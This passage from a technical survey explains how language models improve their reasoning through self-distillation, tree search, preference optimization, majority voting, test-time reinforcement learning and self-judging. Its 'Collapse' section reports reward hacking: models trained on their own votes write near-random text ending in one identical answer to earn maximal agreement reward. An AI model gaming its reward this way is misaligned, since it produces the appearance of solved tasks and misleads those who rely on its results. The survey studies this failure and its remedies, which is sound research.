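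Thinking mode explains more of the difference between the two groups' results. When Kaur and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model with thinking off and tested it with thinking on, it scored 59.0%, almost the same as before training (59.1%). With thinking on for both, it fell to 53.2%. Zhao and colleagues also found almost no change at step 100 in a model of that size, so the two groups largely agree there. Training with thinking off puts little direct pressure on the student to change its long reasoning, which may be why that reasoning survives.

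The gain at 1.7 billion parameters probably came partly from running the teacher in thinking mode and the student without it. Thinking mode produces longer and more careful responses, so the teacher is in effect a stronger model. When Kim and colleagues repeated this setup, the student at first wrote longer responses and became more accurate, but then got steadily worse. With thinking on for both teacher and student, accuracy declined from the start. Zhao and colleagues stopped at 100 steps and note that accuracy can collapse after that, which fits an early gain followed by a decline.

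In Kim and colleagues' experiments, training also did more damage when the teacher's weights slowly followed the student's than when they stayed fixed. A more confident student became a more confident teacher, which made the next student more confident still. This doesn't explain the conflict over OPSD, because both groups kept the teacher fixed in the experiments that conflict. They did use different versions of the loss, and only Zhao and colleagues describe clipping the contribution of individual tokens. Clipping would limit the pressure on words such as "wait", but nobody has tested how much of the conflict it explains.

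SDPO succeeded in chemistry and programming because the tasks were narrow enough for a model to learn a direct route to the answer without exploration. The chemistry set contains 2,400 questions of only six types, and the programming experiments used the same 131 questions for training and testing, though with additional hidden test cases. Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the number of mathematics problems in training. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems with much shorter responses. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On the 2024 AIME, whose problems were not in the training set, scores dropped most for the models trained on the fewest problems.

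In experiments by Kaur and colleagues, a teacher given only the final answer harmed long reasoning much less than one given the full solution, though it also produced smaller gains under tight length limits. Yang and colleagues instead used the reward to determine whether each token becomes more or less likely, and used the teacher with the solution only to determine by how much. A correct attempt that includes "wait" then makes the word more likely, even if the teacher's signal alone would make it less likely. Their model kept improving after OPSD had started to decline, and at 200 steps it outperformed a GRPO model trained for 400. That experiment used a model without a long thinking mode, so it doesn't show whether the method would protect the kind of reasoning that OPSD damaged.

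## Tree search over rationales and training on its results

A tree search scores partial rationales, whereas filtering and GRPO score a rationale only after the model has finished it, when one early mistake may have wasted the rest of the attempt. In a tree search, the model generates several possible next steps, and a program continues the promising ones and returns to an earlier point when a line of reasoning fails. This takes a lot of computation, but the results can serve as training data, so that the model learns to write in one attempt what it previously found only by searching.

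### Tree of thoughts

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a prompting method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The root of the tree is the problem x. Every other node is a partial solution [x, z₁, …, zᵢ], where each z is a "thought", a piece of text that takes the reasoning one step further. An ordinary program runs the search and calls the model to propose thoughts and evaluate partial solutions.

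A thought should be small enough for the model to produce varied candidates and large enough for it to judge whether they help. It can be one equation in arithmetic, one word in a crossword, or a whole plan for an essay. The proposer samples thoughts independently when many different ones are possible. When only a few are possible, it lists several in a single reply to avoid duplicates. The evaluator either rates each partial solution separately or compares several and votes for the best.

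Breadth-first search adds one step to each partial solution it has kept, rates the results and keeps the best b. Depth-first search follows the most promising path until it reaches an answer or the rating falls below a threshold, then goes back to the previous node and tries another branch. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) classifies Yao and colleagues' breadth-first version as beam search, which can never return to a partial solution it has dropped.

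### The Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once. A thought is one equation together with the numbers that remain, so every solution takes three thoughts. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, a search could go as follows:

1. The model proposes first steps, including 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, and 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
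2. The model rates each set of remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It tries 10 + 13 + 13 = 36 and (13 − 10) × 13 = 39, and rates this branch impossible. The program prunes it, correctly, since no combination of these three numbers makes 24. The model rates 4, 4 and 10 as "maybe", so the program keeps that branch.
3. From 4, 4 and 10, the model proposes 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4 and 6, and 4 + 4 = 8, leaving 8 and 10. It rates the first pair "sure" and the second "impossible".
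4. The model finishes with 4 × 6 = 24 and writes the answer as (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard puzzles. They sampled three ratings for each thought and kept up to five partial solutions at each step.

| Method | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3 |
| Chain of thought | 4.0 |
| Self-consistency with 100 samples | 9.0 |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33 |
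| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49 |
| Tree search, keeping one partial solution | 45 |
| Tree search, keeping five | 74 |

Voting barely helped because right answers were rare. If every puzzle had the same 4% chance of success, at least one of 100 chains of thought would be right on 98% of puzzles. The actual figure was 49%, so GPT-4 almost never solved about half of the puzzles by ordinary sampling. Around 60% of its chains had already failed after the first equation, for example by starting with 4 + 9. A tree search can reject such a start before generating any more steps.

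Tree search cost $0.74 per puzzle, compared with $0.47 for 100 chains of thought. In *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023), tree search solved 69% of puzzles with an average of 109 calls to the model, while a single chain needs one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives a higher figure of about 280 calls, based on about 70 nodes with four calls each. Part of the difference may come from how the two papers count calls, since one call can return several ratings. Later algorithms are somewhat more efficient. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports solving 81% of puzzles in the same game with 15,300 tokens per puzzle, fewer than tree of thoughts used.

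The game tests whether a model can search. Nobody needs a language model to solve it, because a short program can check all 1,152 sequences of steps almost instantly. Ignoring the order of subtraction and division, there are 24 ways to choose two numbers and an operation at the first step, 12 at the second and 4 at the third. On GSM8K, where GPT-4 seldom needs to search, a simple tree search raised accuracy on 100 problems only from 86% to 90%.

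### Weak points of the search

Good proposals mattered more than good ratings in the Game of 24. Tree search solved 19% of puzzles when GPT-3.5 both proposed and rated the steps. Using the stronger GPT-4 only to rate steps raised this to 31%, and using it only to propose them raised it to 64%.

Ratings matter more in longer searches. Yao and colleagues used depth-first search on small crosswords, which take up to ten steps. After each new word, GPT-4 judged whether every remaining clue still had a possible answer, and the program backtracked if any clue did not. The search got 60% of words right, compared with 15.6% for chain-of-thought prompting and 20% for a version that could not backtrack.

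The evaluator sometimes rejected correct words, such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", which it classified as a misspelling. With pruning turned off, the search reached full solutions to four of the 20 crosswords, three of which the normal search had missed. But the share of correct words fell to 41.5%, because the program used more of its limited steps on hopeless branches.

Classical search algorithms can avoid this kind of loss. A*, for example, ranks each partial solution by its cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost. If the estimate is never too high, A* is certain to find a lowest-cost solution when one exists. Sharon points out that a language model's ratings don't provide this guarantee. They usually reflect how promising a partial solution looks, rather than a lower limit on the remaining cost. Even programs that run A* over a model's reasoning steps lose the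 guarantee if they estimate the remaining cost this way.

### Chain of Preference Optimization

The simplest way to learn from a search tree is to fine-tune the model on the best path, which is expert iteration with tree search as the expert. This ignores the rejected steps, although they show which alternatives were rated lower in the search. *Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, CPO, that trains on both the chosen and the rejected steps.

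CPO relies on direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt x, one preferred (y_w) and one rejected (y_l). Its loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and β controls how strongly training keeps π close to π_ref. The two models are the same at the start, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.626.

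The formula replaces two stages of an older method, which first trained a network to predict a reward r from people's preferences and then used reinforcement learning to raise that reward. With a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, the best possible model satisfies

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

Rearranging gives r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on x. Under a standard model of choice, people prefer y_w to y_l with probability σ(r_w − r_l). The extra term cancels in this difference, which leaves the expression inside the loss. DPO therefore raises the probability of the observed preferences without a separate reward network. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so it can fall even if both responses become less likely.

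In CPO, the "response" is a single reasoning step, and the prompt is the question plus the steps before it. The procedure has four parts:

1. At each step, the model samples ten possible next thoughts.
2. The same model writes a justification for each and rates it "likely" (10 points) or "impossible" (1 point). The program averages several ratings and keeps the five best thoughts.
3. When the search reaches a final answer, the program marks every thought on the selected path as preferred. It pairs each of these with its siblings, the other thoughts that the model proposed at the same point.
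4. DPO trains the model on these pairs.

No step uses an answer key, so the model's own ratings determine what it learns. The pairs can also be misleading. In the Game of 24 example, if the selected path starts with 13 − 9, CPO would treat 10 − 4 as a worse first step, even though it leads to the same solution. Zhang and colleagues tried choosing only the lowest-rated siblings, which might avoid some of these pairs, but it made little difference.

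They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The seven datasets covered questions that require combining several facts, fact-checking, and arithmetic word problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent and average time per question in seconds.

| Model | Trained on best path | CPO | Tree search | Time, CPO | Time, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
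| Llama 2 7B | 38.3 | 40.9 | 39.1 | 37.9 | 1,749 |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.1 | 45.2 | 45.8 | 56.2 | 2,187 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.8 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 47.9 | 4,229 |

CPO raised accuracy over ordinary chain-of-thought prompting by 4.3 points on average and 9.7 points at most. To reach about the same accuracy, the untrained models needed a tree search that took 57.5 times as long on average. Two of the trained models did slightly better than the search that supplied their training data. This may be because training averages over many ratings, while a bad rating can ruin a single search.

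Training on the best path alone lowered Mistral's accuracy on arithmetic from over 65% to 59.0%, whereas CPO raised it to 69.3%. But in tests of the smaller Llama on one set of questions, CPO made the model worse when the training pairs came from fewer than 80 questions, and the benefit leveled off after about 120.

Pairing whole paths instead of steps worked worse than training on the best path alone. Suppose two paths both begin "5 + 4 = 9, and 9 + 2 =", but one ends in 11 and the other in 15. The shared text's contributions to the gradient cancel, so training acts only on the last number. On the dataset Zhang and colleagues examined, such shared openings made up 28% of the text. CPO compares each earlier step separately, so those steps still affect the model.

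### Training on searches with their dead ends

Both best-path training and CPO teach a model to find the right step immediately. Xiang and colleagues doubt that this is enough for hard problems, because a finished solution leaves out most of the work that produced it. They illustrate this with the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, in which a line turns around one point of a set until it touches another. The solution is a few sentences long and requires no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. Its first step, choosing a line that divides the points roughly in half, makes little sense to someone who doesn't already know how the argument ends.

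In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models on the whole search, including its dead ends. They wrote each search as a single text that lists the states it visited, its choices and the points where it went back. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, the text might record a search that tries 4 + 9, fails to find a solution with the remaining 10, 13 and 13 in several attempts, returns to the start and then tries 13 − 9.

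Stream of Search used the number game Countdown. Simple programs with 12 different search strategies produced 500,000 searches, written out as text, and only 57% of them found a solution. The researchers trained a model with 250 million parameters from scratch on these searches and another on the shortest correct solutions to the same problems. On new problems, the model trained on searches solved 51.3% and the model trained on solutions solved 25.7%, although the latter had seen many more correct solutions.

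The search model can try many combinations in one response, while the other model commits to a single path, so some of the search model's advantage may come from using more computation per problem. Still, it had learned to search without an outside program. It kept track of the numbers, did the arithmetic and decided when to go back, with about two arithmetic mistakes per search. Its accuracy was slightly below the average of the programs it had learned from, which never make such mistakes.

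After training the model to imitate programs, Gandhi and colleagues trained it on its own searches, using STaR in one experiment and, in another, a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct, short searches. In each round of STaR, the model wrote searches at a temperature of 0.8 until it had 100,000 correct ones to train on. The improved models solved 36% of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the original programs could solve.

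A larger model also benefited from training on searches. In *Algorithm of Thoughts*, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 900 example searches raised its score on the Game of 24 from 3% to 63%. The same number of ordinary chain-of-thought examples raised it only to 12%.

If a search fails, a known solution can help repair it. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) finds the point where the model's own search missed a necessary step, inserts the step and has the model continue from there. Like rationalization, this uses the solution to create training text, but it keeps the model's failed attempts. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the solution-guided responses that made models worse did not include failed attempts.

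### rStar-Math

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, repeated search and training over four rounds, using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Instead of keeping a fixed number of partial solutions at each step, MCTS returns to the root many times and uses earlier results to decide where to go next. A common rule picks the next step s with the highest value of

Q(s) + c · √(ln N(parent) / N(s)),

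where Q(s) is the average result of earlier attempts through s, N counts visits, and c is a constant. The first term favors steps that have worked well, and the second favors steps that the search has rarely tried. After each attempt reaches an answer, the program updates Q for all the steps on its path.

Guan and colleagues had the model write Python code alongside each step, and discarded steps whose code failed to run. They used the search results to train two small models. One learned from the successful paths to write solutions. The other, a process preference model, learned to score steps from pairs in which one step had led to better results. The researchers used pairs because the search estimates each step's value well enough to tell a strong step from a weak one, but too roughly to give an exact score. The improved models then guided the search in the next round, much as the apprentice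 guided the expert in Hex.

Over the four rounds, the researchers collected millions of solutions to 747,000 problems. Accuracy on MATH rose from 58.8% for the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 90.0%, 4.5 points above OpenAI's o1-preview. On AIME, the system solved an average of eight out of 15 problems.

These figures include the benefit of search during the test, so they don't show how much the model improved at answering in one attempt. A much larger DeepSeek model wrote the solutions in the first round, although Guan and colleagues say that their method doesn't distill from stronger models. Only the Qwen model went through all four rounds. Three other small models learned from the solutions it found in the last round.

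### Why DeepSeek gave up tree search

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek tried a similar loop while developing R1. They had the model mark the separate steps of its reasoning, used MCTS with a value network to find answers, and trained both the model and the network on the results. They abandoned the method when they tried to scale it up.

One difficulty with tree search was the size of the search space. A chess position allows a few dozen moves, while a language model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens at each step. Guo and colleagues limited how far the search could extend each node, but the model could then get stuck on solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best overall.

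The other reason was that Guo and colleagues found it hard to train a value network that could evaluate unfinished reasoning accurately. The value network guides every step of the search, so it limits the quality of the results. DeepMind's AlphaGo improved at Go because its value network and its search kept improving each other, but Guo and colleagues could not reproduce this with text. They concluded that MCTS with a good value network can help a model answer questions, but that using MCTS to improve the model repeatedly remains difficult.

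This doesn't necessarily contradict rStar-Math's success. Guan and colleagues worked only on mathematics, could check some steps by running code, and reported results that included the benefit of search at test time. DeepSeek wanted a method that would keep improving a much larger model on many kinds of tasks, and GRPO already did this without a value network.

### Trees inside reinforcement learning

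Newer methods use trees to improve GRPO itself. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it discourages good steps in an attempt that fails. With a tree, the model writes several continuations from the same unfinished rationale h, and the share that reach the right answer is an estimate of its value, V(h). The advantage of a step that leads from h to h′ is then

A = V(h′) − V(h).

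For example, suppose half of all attempts at a question succeed. After a certain first step, three-quarters succeed, but after the second step only one-quarter do. The first step gets an advantage of +0.25 and the second gets −0.5.

The current model generates the continuations, so the estimates stay up to date as it changes. By contrast, a separate network that learned from old searches how to score steps becomes outdated during training, as *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) points out. Trees can also reduce computation, because several attempts share the same opening. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this sharing to reduce the text and tool calls needed to train agents (models that act through software tools).

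*TreeRL* (2025) gives each step a weighted sum of two advantages, one relative to the step before it and one relative to the overall success rate on the question. In the example, the second step's advantage would be −0.5 relative to the first step and −0.25 relative to the overall success rate. TreeRL branches at tokens where the model is most uncertain. Other methods branch between reasoning steps, and *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) describes one that samples several final answers after each completed piece of reasoning.

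Uncertainty can be a poor guide to where branching is useful. A model may be unsure whether to write "so" or "thus", but both lead to the same result. Khomich, Hermansson and Hakimi (2026), in *EPIG-Tree*, instead place branches where they expect to learn most about the policy gradient for the computation spent. For a rationale h, they split the variance of its contribution to the gradient into two parts:

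μ² Var[ψ(a)Q(a)] + μ² E[ψ(a)ψ(a)ᵀσ²(a)].

Here a is a possible next step, μ is how often training reaches h, ψ(a) is the gradient of log π(a|h), Q(a) is the average reward after a, and σ²(a) is the variance of that reward. Trying more next steps reduces the uncertainty in the first part, and writing more continuations after the same step reduces it in the second. The best number of continuations is proportional to μ‖ψ(a)‖σ(a)/√c, where c is the compute used by one continuation. If one step's continuations use four times as much compute as another's and all else is equal, the first step should get half as many.

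On a small set of MATH problems, this method reached 38.2% accuracy, compared with 20.6% for ordinary GRPO. On hard GSM8K problems, branching by uncertainty did best, with 82.8%. Khomich and colleagues ran each experiment only once and say that the differences between ways of placing branches are within the noise. Fixing a programming error that applied the advantages to the wrong tokens had a larger effect, raising their method's score on the hard GSM8K problems from 54.7% to 78.1%. In Wordle, a word-guessing game with several turns, their method won 85.0% of games, compared with 79.0% for ordinary GRPO.

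### When an explicit tree still pays

For short puzzles, a model can often do the whole search in one response. When the examples in the prompt showed searches with dead ends, GPT-4 solved 71% of Game of 24 puzzles in a single call, slightly more than the tree search solved with 109 calls in the same comparison. Reasoning models such as R1-Zero also check their work and change approach without any outside program. Xiang and colleagues think that OpenAI's o1 models search in this way too, partly because their lead over other models grows on harder problems. The growing lead fits this idea but could have other causes.

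An explicit tree still has an advantage when a search is too long for one response. Searches for Countdown problems with five numbers can run to 60,000 tokens, and a model working in a single trace has to keep every dead end in its context. In a tree, each call needs only the current path, and the program can explore several branches at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. How well tree search works depends on the evaluator. Programs that can test partial solutions exactly would help most, but none of the systems Sharon surveyed used an exact calculation to estimate how far a partial solution was from the goal. They used exact checks only on finished answers or to rule out invalid steps.

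Trees may also help when a task has many good answers, as long as the branches differ. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) asked for eight responses to each creative-writing prompt. At a temperature of 0.7, an ordinary one-step tree produced 2.27 distinct responses on average, fewer than the 2.59 from independent chains of thought. When a program gave each branch a different instruction, such as a personality or an audience to write for, the number rose to 4.57 and the responses got higher quality ratings.

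Tree search is more attractive for training than for answering every question, because developers run the search once and the model can then answer in a single attempt. It still has to do better than spending the same computation on more independent attempts. The evidence that it does is strongest where a model gets a clear result after each of several actions, as in Wordle. In single-answer mathematics, the results of Khomich and colleagues support giving credit to individual steps but don't yet show that it matters where the tree branches.

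## Learning without an answer key

Most of the methods described so far need a known answer or a set of test cases. Many questions have neither, and nobody can supply answers to problems that experts can't solve. Without an answer key, training can reward the answers that the model gives most often or those that the model judges good. The model can also write new questions whose answers a program can check.

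### Self-consistency

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google introduced self-consistency in 2022 as a way to answer questions without further training. The model samples several rationales for a question, and the most common final answer wins. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a family that orders a $10 appetizer and four main courses at $20 each, then tips 20% of the total. Two rationales reach $108. A third leaves out the appetizer and reaches $96, so $108 wins the vote. Voting works well when faulty rationales lead to many different answers and sound ones all lead to the same answer.

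The winning answer can be wrong, but its share of the votes is a useful measure of confidence. Huang and colleagues found that answers to the GSM8K training questions were more often right when they had a larger share.

### Training on the majority answer

Huang and colleagues used the winning answer in place of the known one that STaR needs. They tested the method on PaLM with 540 billion parameters:

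1. The model reads a few worked examples and writes 32 rationales for each training question, at a temperature of 0.7.
2. A program finds the most common answer and keeps every rationale that reaches it.
3. The program turns each of these rationales into four training texts. Two have worked examples in the prompt and two don't. In each pair, one text trains the model to write the rationale and the other to give the answer alone.
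4. The researchers fine-tune the model on all these texts, up to 128 per question.

The table shows the percentage of GSM8K test problems solved.

| PaLM 540B | Answer alone | One rationale | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9 | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| After training | 32.2 | 73.5 | 82.1 |
| After training without rationales | 23.6 | 61.6 | – |
| After training on questions it wrote | – | 66.2 | 78.1 |

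After training, a single rationale was almost as accurate as a vote had been before. Voting also became more accurate, so the model did more than learn to reproduce its old votes. When the researchers left the rationales out of the training texts, the gain for a single rationale fell from 17 points to 5.

For the last row, the model wrote new questions based on 10 real ones, and a program kept those on which the model's answers largely agreed. Training on these questions produced more than half of the gain from training on real questions. In the main experiment, people still supplied the questions and the worked examples, but no answers to the training questions.

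The best temperature for voting rose from 0.7 to 1.2 after training. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model's outputs had become less varied. That could make repeating the procedure less useful, because voting is no better than taking a single sample once every rationale reaches the same answer.

### How voting can help or harm

In an invented example, a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time, one wrong answer 35% of the time and another 25%. With enough samples, the right answer wins the vote. Now suppose the right answer has 35% and a wrong one has 40%. If each round of training doubles the winner's probability relative to the other answers, the right answer's share changes as follows.

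| Rounds of training | Right answer starts at 40% and leads | Right answer starts at 35% and trails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% |

A five-point difference at the start determines whether the model becomes almost always right or almost always wrong. Luck also matters when a vote uses few samples. With 32 samples, a right answer that the model gives 40% of the time, against 35% and 25% for two wrong answers, would still lose about four votes in ten.

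*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that an answer's probability approaches 100% if it remains the model's most common answer and each update makes it more likely. The researchers also trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confident answers. For 22 of them, training did not change whether the model's most likely answer was right.

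In practice, a model that trains to convergence on a set of questions can become considerably more accurate than its initial votes. If training on one question had no effect on the others, its final accuracy would only match that of those votes.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns the majority vote into a reward for reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes 64 responses. A response earns 1 if it agrees with the most common answer and 0 otherwise, and GRPO trains the model on 32 of the responses. The votes come from the current model, so the labels can improve as it does. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions, without seeing their answers.

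The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

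Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on. After training, a smaller Qwen model's average accuracy on AMC problems was more than 20 points higher than that of its initial votes.

Some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. Before training, the smaller Qwen model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the 3,072-token limit. After training, it solved 71.2% of them in an average of 624 tokens. Part of the improvement probably came from learning to finish within the limit and state its answer in the expected form.

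Zuo and colleagues also looked at why training works when many votes are wrong. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME, the initial vote was right on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose ten responses contain the right answer once, one wrong answer twice and seven other wrong answers once each. The vote picks the repeated wrong answer. The seven other wrong responses correctly get zero, so seven of the ten rewards are correct. But both responses that get a positive reward are wrong, so a high share of correct rewards doesn't explain how the model improves.

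### How wrong votes cancel out

A better explanation is that training on one question also affects the model's responses to others. Each training step combines the gradients for many questions into one update to the weights they share. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, calculated that a question's own gradient typically accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. A wrong vote therefore has little influence even on its own question, unless the wrong votes on many questions push the model in the same direction.

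To see why, suppose that each of B questions contributes a useful push of size μ in a shared direction. A fraction ε of the questions also has a wrong vote, which adds an error of size s in a random direction. The useful pushes add up to Bμ, while random errors partly cancel and grow only to about s√(εB). The ratio of error to useful signal is then

(s/μ) · √(ε/B),

which halves when the batch becomes four times as large. If the errors all point the same way, they add up to εBs, and a larger batch doesn't help.

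Wilson and colleagues compared the updates from votes and from true answers on the same responses, using five models. After they corrected for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction, within measurement precision. When they then flipped 20% of the true labels at random, the update kept its direction (a cosine of about 1). When they instead flipped 20% by a rule based on response length, the cosine fell to 0.29, and when they flipped about 30% this way, it was negative. Votes should therefore be most dangerous where a model makes the same kind of mistake on many questions, as it would with a common misconception.

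Rewarding agreement with the true answer still produced a better model than rewarding agreement with the vote. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each reward and tested it on MATH500. Training on votes raised the accuracy of a single response by 23.7 points, and training on true answers raised it by 26.2. The accuracy of a vote among 64 responses rose by only 2.6 points after training on votes, compared with 9.9 after training on true answers. Training on votes thus mainly brought the accuracy of single responses closer to what voting could already achieve.

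### Models that judge their own outputs

Voting needs short answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for essays or summaries. For these, a model can score its own responses. *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Weizhe Yuan and colleagues, gave this approach its name. The model writes several responses to an instruction and scores each one, and DPO trains it to prefer those with high scores. The improved model then writes and scores the responses in the next round. The outside signal comes from a starting set of human-written examples of following instructions and scoring responses.

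Pang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation*, trained small models of up to 780 million parameters using the models' own judgments of their answers. A frozen copy of the original model judged whether answers to reasoning problems were correct and scored translations and summaries from 1 to 10. Freezing the copy kept the standard the same while the model being trained changed. Accuracy on reasoning tasks rose by 5.6%. People supplied the questions and the evaluation prompts, but no answers or scores.

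The method assumes that judging is easier than writing. Pang and colleagues tested this by asking models to write a sentence containing certain words and then say whether they had succeeded. The smaller models' judgments were right about 15% more often than their sentences. This is weak evidence, since a yes-or-no judgment is more likely than a sentence to be right by luck. On summaries and translations, the model's preferences correlated only weakly with standard quality measures (0.16 to 0.29).

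The assumption is safer for tasks such as the game Countdown, where checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. He and colleagues took a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that could already follow instructions and trained it on its own verdicts in this game. Its accuracy rose from just over 60% to over 80%. The base version improved with one wording of the judging prompt but not with another.

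### Models that write their own questions

Other systems also have the model write the questions. In *SeRL* (2025), a model writes new questions and labels them by majority vote. R-Zero (2025) divides the work between a proposer and a solver. According to He and colleagues, the proposer gets the most reward when the solver is about 50% confident in its answer, and loses reward for repeating itself. The solver trains on answers chosen by majority vote.

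R-Zero looks for questions on which the solver's most common answer gets only about half of the responses. These questions are hard enough to teach the solver something, and they suit GRPO, which needs both successes and failures in a group. But a vote is least reliable on these same questions, so the labels R-Zero takes from it are more likely to be wrong. A program extracts and compares the answers, but nothing outside the model checks whether they are correct.

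Absolute Zero (2025) avoids this problem by using code. The model writes programming problems of suitable difficulty, and a code interpreter determines the right answers and checks the model's solutions. For example, the model could write a short program and an input, then try to predict the output. Running the program gives the true output, even if nobody has seen the problem before. But running it doesn't show whether the problem was worth solving, so the model still needs a reward for writing useful problems.

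The same approach works wherever checking is easy and reliable. He and colleagues mention LADDER, which trains on integrals and checks each proposed solution numerically at sample points, and AlphaProof, which trains on formal mathematics with a proof checker. They expect such checks to support longer training than votes can, because a compiler or proof checker remains just as reliable when the model changes.

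### Collapse

Majority votes become less reliable when training continues for too long. In one experiment, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes for about 17,400 mathematics problems. At first it improved about as quickly as a model trained on the true answers. Its accuracy on other tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while its reward for agreeing with the majority suddenly rose. The model trained on the true answers kept improving.

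The collapsed model wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This earned the highest possible reward because all the responses agreed. In a similar case from *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on votes worked through a problem correctly and then gave 0 as its final answer.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five different rewards in a small Qwen model. One was the majority vote, and the others measured the model's confidence in its own text. The majority vote was among the slowest to fail. Rewarding the total probability of a response made responses too short, because every extra token lowers the total. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token made the model repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

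*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that long training on votes failed for every model tested except one specialized in mathematics. Long training with a reward for confidence failed for all of them.

### Remedies

Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked. This requires a small answer key, but labeling 1% of the problems was enough because accuracy peaked at about the same time on every test. Another way, which requires no answer key, was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, those on which the model's answers agreed most. The model then kept improving through three passes over the data and did about as well as one trained on true answers to all the problems.

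The third was to take all the votes from the original model before training, so the labels stayed fixed. Training became more stable and reached similar accuracy. However, Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but much less useful for the current model. Their runs lasted only 20 steps, so fixed labels may slow early learning but still help over several hundred steps.

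Training on few problems also prevents collapse. In experiments by He and colleagues, training for 600 steps was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Training on small sets changed the model less overall. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model soon settles on an answer to each problem, after which all its responses get the same reward and it stops learning. This could explain why TTRL is stable on a short exam. He and colleagues also chose 32 problems on which nearly all the votes were wrong, and the model trained on them still improved on AIME and AMC.

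Another remedy is to compare a model's answers to a question with its answers to a rephrased version, which makes agreement harder to fake. *Co-rewarding* does this, and usually did better than voting on the original questions, the rephrased ones or both together. In *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) proved that the smallest change that makes a model consistent brings it closer, on average, to any ideal model that is itself consistent. For example, suppose a model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question with probability 0.8 in one wording and 0.4 in another. Replacing both with their average, 0.6, reduces the sum of the squared errors from 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40 to 2 × 0.4² = 0.32. Making the answers consistent doesn't help when a model already gives the same wrong answer to both wordings.

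*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds checks by an outside tool to the vote, which can stop a popular wrong answer from gaining more support each round. The checks restore some of the outside feedback that voting was meant to replace.

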